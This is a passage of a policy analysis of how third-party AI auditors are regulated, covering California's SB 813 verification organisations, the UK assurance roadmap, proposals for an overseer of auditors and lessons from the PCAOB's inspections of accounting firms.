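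The law does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. That rules out the kind of check New York's Comptroller made on published bias audits.

The agency may investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The law sets no fines and requires no routine inspections. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and received very few. California has one advantage because its auditors may not stop employees from reporting misconduct or punish them for it. Testers who know that their firm ran 60 tests instead of 300 are a much better source of complaints than rejected job applicants.

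The law treats accountants differently from other auditors. They have to register, but the law presumes they meet its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. The same presumption covers any further conduct standards the agency adopts. If the agency decides an accountant has broken the law, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates. This spares accountants from following two similar sets of rules, but it means a standard written specifically for AI audits might not bind the largest firms in the market.

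### How SB 813 lost its legal protection

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). It began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep records. In March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan for private certifiers of AI, and he and several committees revised the bill repeatedly over the next 17 months. The table combines the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) with the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

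| Version | Who oversees the private verifiers | What their approval is worth in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | A defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The attorney general, who must also write rules on conflicts of interest | A court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, until evidence shows otherwise |
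| January 2026 | A new state commission | Nothing specified |
| July 2026 | The same, with two tiers of safety standards | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | The same |

Certification was voluntary in the March 2025 version, which offered the defence as a reward for taking part. McNerney argued that independent experts could keep standards up to date without burdening developers with red tape. A group of academics and civil-society experts added that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to regulate. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praised the voluntary approach as predictable but warned legislators against deciding too early who should do the certifying.

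The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), was hostile to the bill. The committee imagined a company that installs certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious faults and keeps the cars on the road. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about one might help a plaintiff prove intent. The committee expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients, and noted that a certifier's only punishment would be losing its status.

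The best objection came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members would have lost work under the bill. They pointed out that a court can already accept a company's compliance with a good industry standard as evidence of reasonable care. A developer with a sound certificate would therefore gain little from the defence. The defence would help most when the certifier's standard was poor, and the injured person would bear the cost.

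The defence would also have put more pressure on certifiers. If a certificate could save a developer $50 million in damages, the developer would pay a great deal for it and look hard for a certifier willing to grant it. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

Still, supporters were right that a voluntary scheme needs some reward. The committee suggested that trust from customers and government buyers could be enough, but the low demand for audits elsewhere makes this doubtful.

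#### What the final law does

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs, the application process and the procedures for removing an IVO. It must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of AI systems, employ people with enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Each year, an IVO must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature. It doesn't have to report how many clients it assessed or how many did badly.

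No company has to hire an IVO. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. Working groups will help the agency identify standards, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, still opposed the bill after legislators removed the commission in August. It objected that applicants would not need minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Most of these gaps remain in the final text, although the agency could fill them when it writes the criteria. The group also feared that companies would buy audits defensively because courts may consider them. This objection is less persuasive, since companies could already offer audits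 as evidence. The group also complained, fairly, that the bill doesn't explain how a standard becomes "identified", which may determine an audit's role in a lawsuit.

### Rules for a market that barely exists

California has written rules for auditors before requiring many audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) that, as of July, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in the state. Legislators had removed such a requirement from several bills, including the one that became California's law on frontier developers.

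Industry groups told legislators that the auditing "ecosystem" was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures and no framework for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that this gap, rather than a lack of interest, was the main obstacle to requiring audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 study of how to professionalise AI assurance points to firms' weak incentive to buy it. Both explanations are plausible, and together they describe a deadlock in which legislators hold off on requiring audits until there are established auditors, who in turn need customers. The Illinois audits due from 2028 may help break it. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which a California designation would be one way to show.

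Virginia has only ordered a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), passed as HB 797, directed a legislative commission to assess whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The commission had to consider the risks of AI in the state, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. It had to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, and the legislature gave it $25,000 for the work, according to Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That would pay for perhaps a few months of one analyst's time. The Transparency Coalition hopes for a licensing bill in early 2027.

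The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026, goes much further than either state. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would make the largest frontier developers hire a licensed IVO twice a year. A federal centre would license the IVOs, discipline those that broke the rules, receive the results of their audits and refer cases for enforcement. Unlike California's agency, the centre would have every audit report, so it could compare them and might notice if one IVO never found anything wrong.

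### Britain's voluntary route

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with the first, by working towards a profession.

Its reasons are mostly sound. Best practice is still changing, so a certificate for a process might imply agreement that does not exist and discourage firms from improving their methods. Certification can also be slow. In cyber security, approval under one well-known international scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms found it too expensive. Accreditation was difficult because assurance firms do such different kinds of work. The government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, so it planned to start with a voluntary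 code of ethics and a description of the skills the work needs.

The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum warning that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A qualified professional would be more likely to recognise bad tools, but a code of ethics will not identify them. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026.

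Progress since then has been slow. The government launched a consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, and techUK, a trade association, leads its industry advisory group, according to techUK's 2026 article *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's first-year tasks: the code, the skills framework and a map of the information that assurance providers need from clients. All three were still in progress a year after the roadmap, according to techUK's *One year on*. The consortium has yet to decide whether to certify professionals or register them. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* assigns that question to one of the consortium's working groups.

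A voluntary code can help an honest auditor resist a client, because she can say her profession forbids what the client wants. But it has little influence over auditors who never sign it. California will at least be able to remove auditors from its register, although it has chosen a less demanding test of competence than a professional exam. Neither government plans regular inspections of finished audits.

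### Proposals for an overseer

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, argued that audits alone would not make companies accountable and that the surrounding institutions mattered more. It proposed a stronger body, an audit oversight board like the one that supervises American financial auditors. The board would vet AI auditors and could help them get access, even if the company had not invited them. This would address auditors' fear of losing access, which payment reform would not.

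In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum number of serious accidents per million miles. One regulator might inspect code, and another might monitor cars on the road. They would compete to meet the target at the lowest cost, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed it.

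This differs from the first version of SB 813, in which certification was voluntary and the attorney general would have judged certifiers' plans more than their results. Judging results is better where results are visible. Accidents per million miles can be counted, for example, and a private regulator that was lenient with its clients would soon have worse figures than its rivals. Judging results works much less well for rare catastrophes. If a careless regulator raises the yearly chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 100, there is still a 90 per cent chance that nothing happens in ten years, and the government would see the same record as it would from a careful regulator. The careless regulator would probably also charge less and have more clients.

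Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors". Their higher assurance levels depend on one, because readers who can't check an auditor's work themselves need to know that someone else has.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An overseer could make the first two problems worse if it only checks whether auditors followed a standard, because auditors will then concentrate on whatever the standard covers. For example, an overseer of New York's bias auditors could have confirmed that every ratio was correct without asking about age discrimination, which the law leaves out. The danger of protecting companies more than the public was clearest in the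 early versions of SB 813.

### What inspections have done for accounting

The model for most of these proposals is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron collapsed. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with it. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and it can fine or bar auditors. Fees from listed companies and brokers provide most of its money, so no single audit firm can cut off its funding.

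The board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits the inspectors examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest firms, the share fell from 26 to 20 per cent over the same period.

These rates measure the quality of the auditors' evidence, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor may have accepted a client's sales figures without enough checks even though the figures were correct. The rates also don't describe all audits, because inspectors mostly choose those they consider risky. A fall in the rates could mean that auditors improved, that inspectors chose easier cases, or that inspectors became more lenient. Anyone who sets up a similar board for AI should have it inspect some audits at random, to make its rates easier to compare from year to year.

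Better evidence that inspection works comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments, including China's, long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that refused inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is less conclusive than the randomised trial in Gujarat, which included repeat visits.

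Overseers can fail too. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, and some of its partners obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, then reworked those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the federal markets regulator a $50 million penalty, partly for this. An overseer of AI auditors would have a worse problem because it would recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors and developers. It would need rules on changing jobs at least as strict as those that California dropped. An overseer also needs political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the markets regulator, though the final law left this out.

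Because there are so few frontier developers, their auditors depend heavily on them, but inspecting those auditors would also be easier. Suppose an honest report costs an auditor $200,000 in expected fees, and an inspector who reads a file spots a lenient audit 80 per cent of the time. If the inspector reads one file in 20, the chance of exposure is 4 per cent, and leniency pays unless exposure would cost the auditor more than $5 million. If the inspector reads every file, a loss of just over $250,000 is enough to make leniency unprofitable. The PCAOB could not afford to read every file, but the Illinois law probably covers fewer than a dozen developers, and a modest team could review all their audits each year.

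Deciding what counts as enough evidence is harder. An accounting inspector can compare the audit file with detailed auditing standards. An AI inspector could check that the auditor ran the tests she reported, recorded the model's version and read the documents she cited. But there is no settled standard for how many attempts at a dangerous task are enough, or how much skill the testers should have. *Outsider Oversight* and the other proposals would therefore be more useful at first for catching carelessness and dishonesty than for judging an auditor's methods.

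### Too few auditors

All of these checks need qualified people, who are scarce. The UK government reports that assurance firms struggle to find staff who combine machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, and that nobody is yet sure which combination the work needs. An overseer, a licensing agency and a group of standard-writers would all take some of these people away from auditing. Independence rules reduce the supply further. Many of the people who best understand frontier models recently worked for a developer, and California will bar them for a year from auditing their old work there. Barring them from one client is reasonable, but it could be a serious restriction in a field with so few clients.

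California's best answer to the shortage is to judge the team instead of the individual. A firm must show that its people have the necessary skills between them, so an accountant who can test controls may work with a specialist who can attack models. This is more realistic than a single exam for a job that combines several professions.

Entry rules also favour large firms. A register fee, a written procedure and ten years of stored records cost a firm with 10,000 employees almost nothing per audit, but meeting these requirements may take up much of a three-person firm's year. Large accounting firms also have their exemption in California. The Business Software Alliance would prefer a rule that requires a long record of similar audits. Such a rule would exclude most new specialists, although small organisations such as METR and Apollo Research currently do some of the deepest testing of frontier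 models.

Accounting offers some evidence of what happens when rules for auditors tighten. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in a 2011 study that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These auditors had worse records than the ones that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely to warn of financial trouble. This suggests the new rules mainly drove out poor auditors, although they also left companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

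The result may not apply to AI auditing. Accounting had agreed standards and a history of reviewed audits, so small firms with poor records had reason to expect trouble from inspectors. A strict entry test for AI auditors would have to rely on size, age or paperwork, none of which shows who can find a fault in a model. Regulators could instead admit small firms provisionally and inspect their first few audits closely. This would cost more than checking application forms, but regulators would be judging new auditors by their work.
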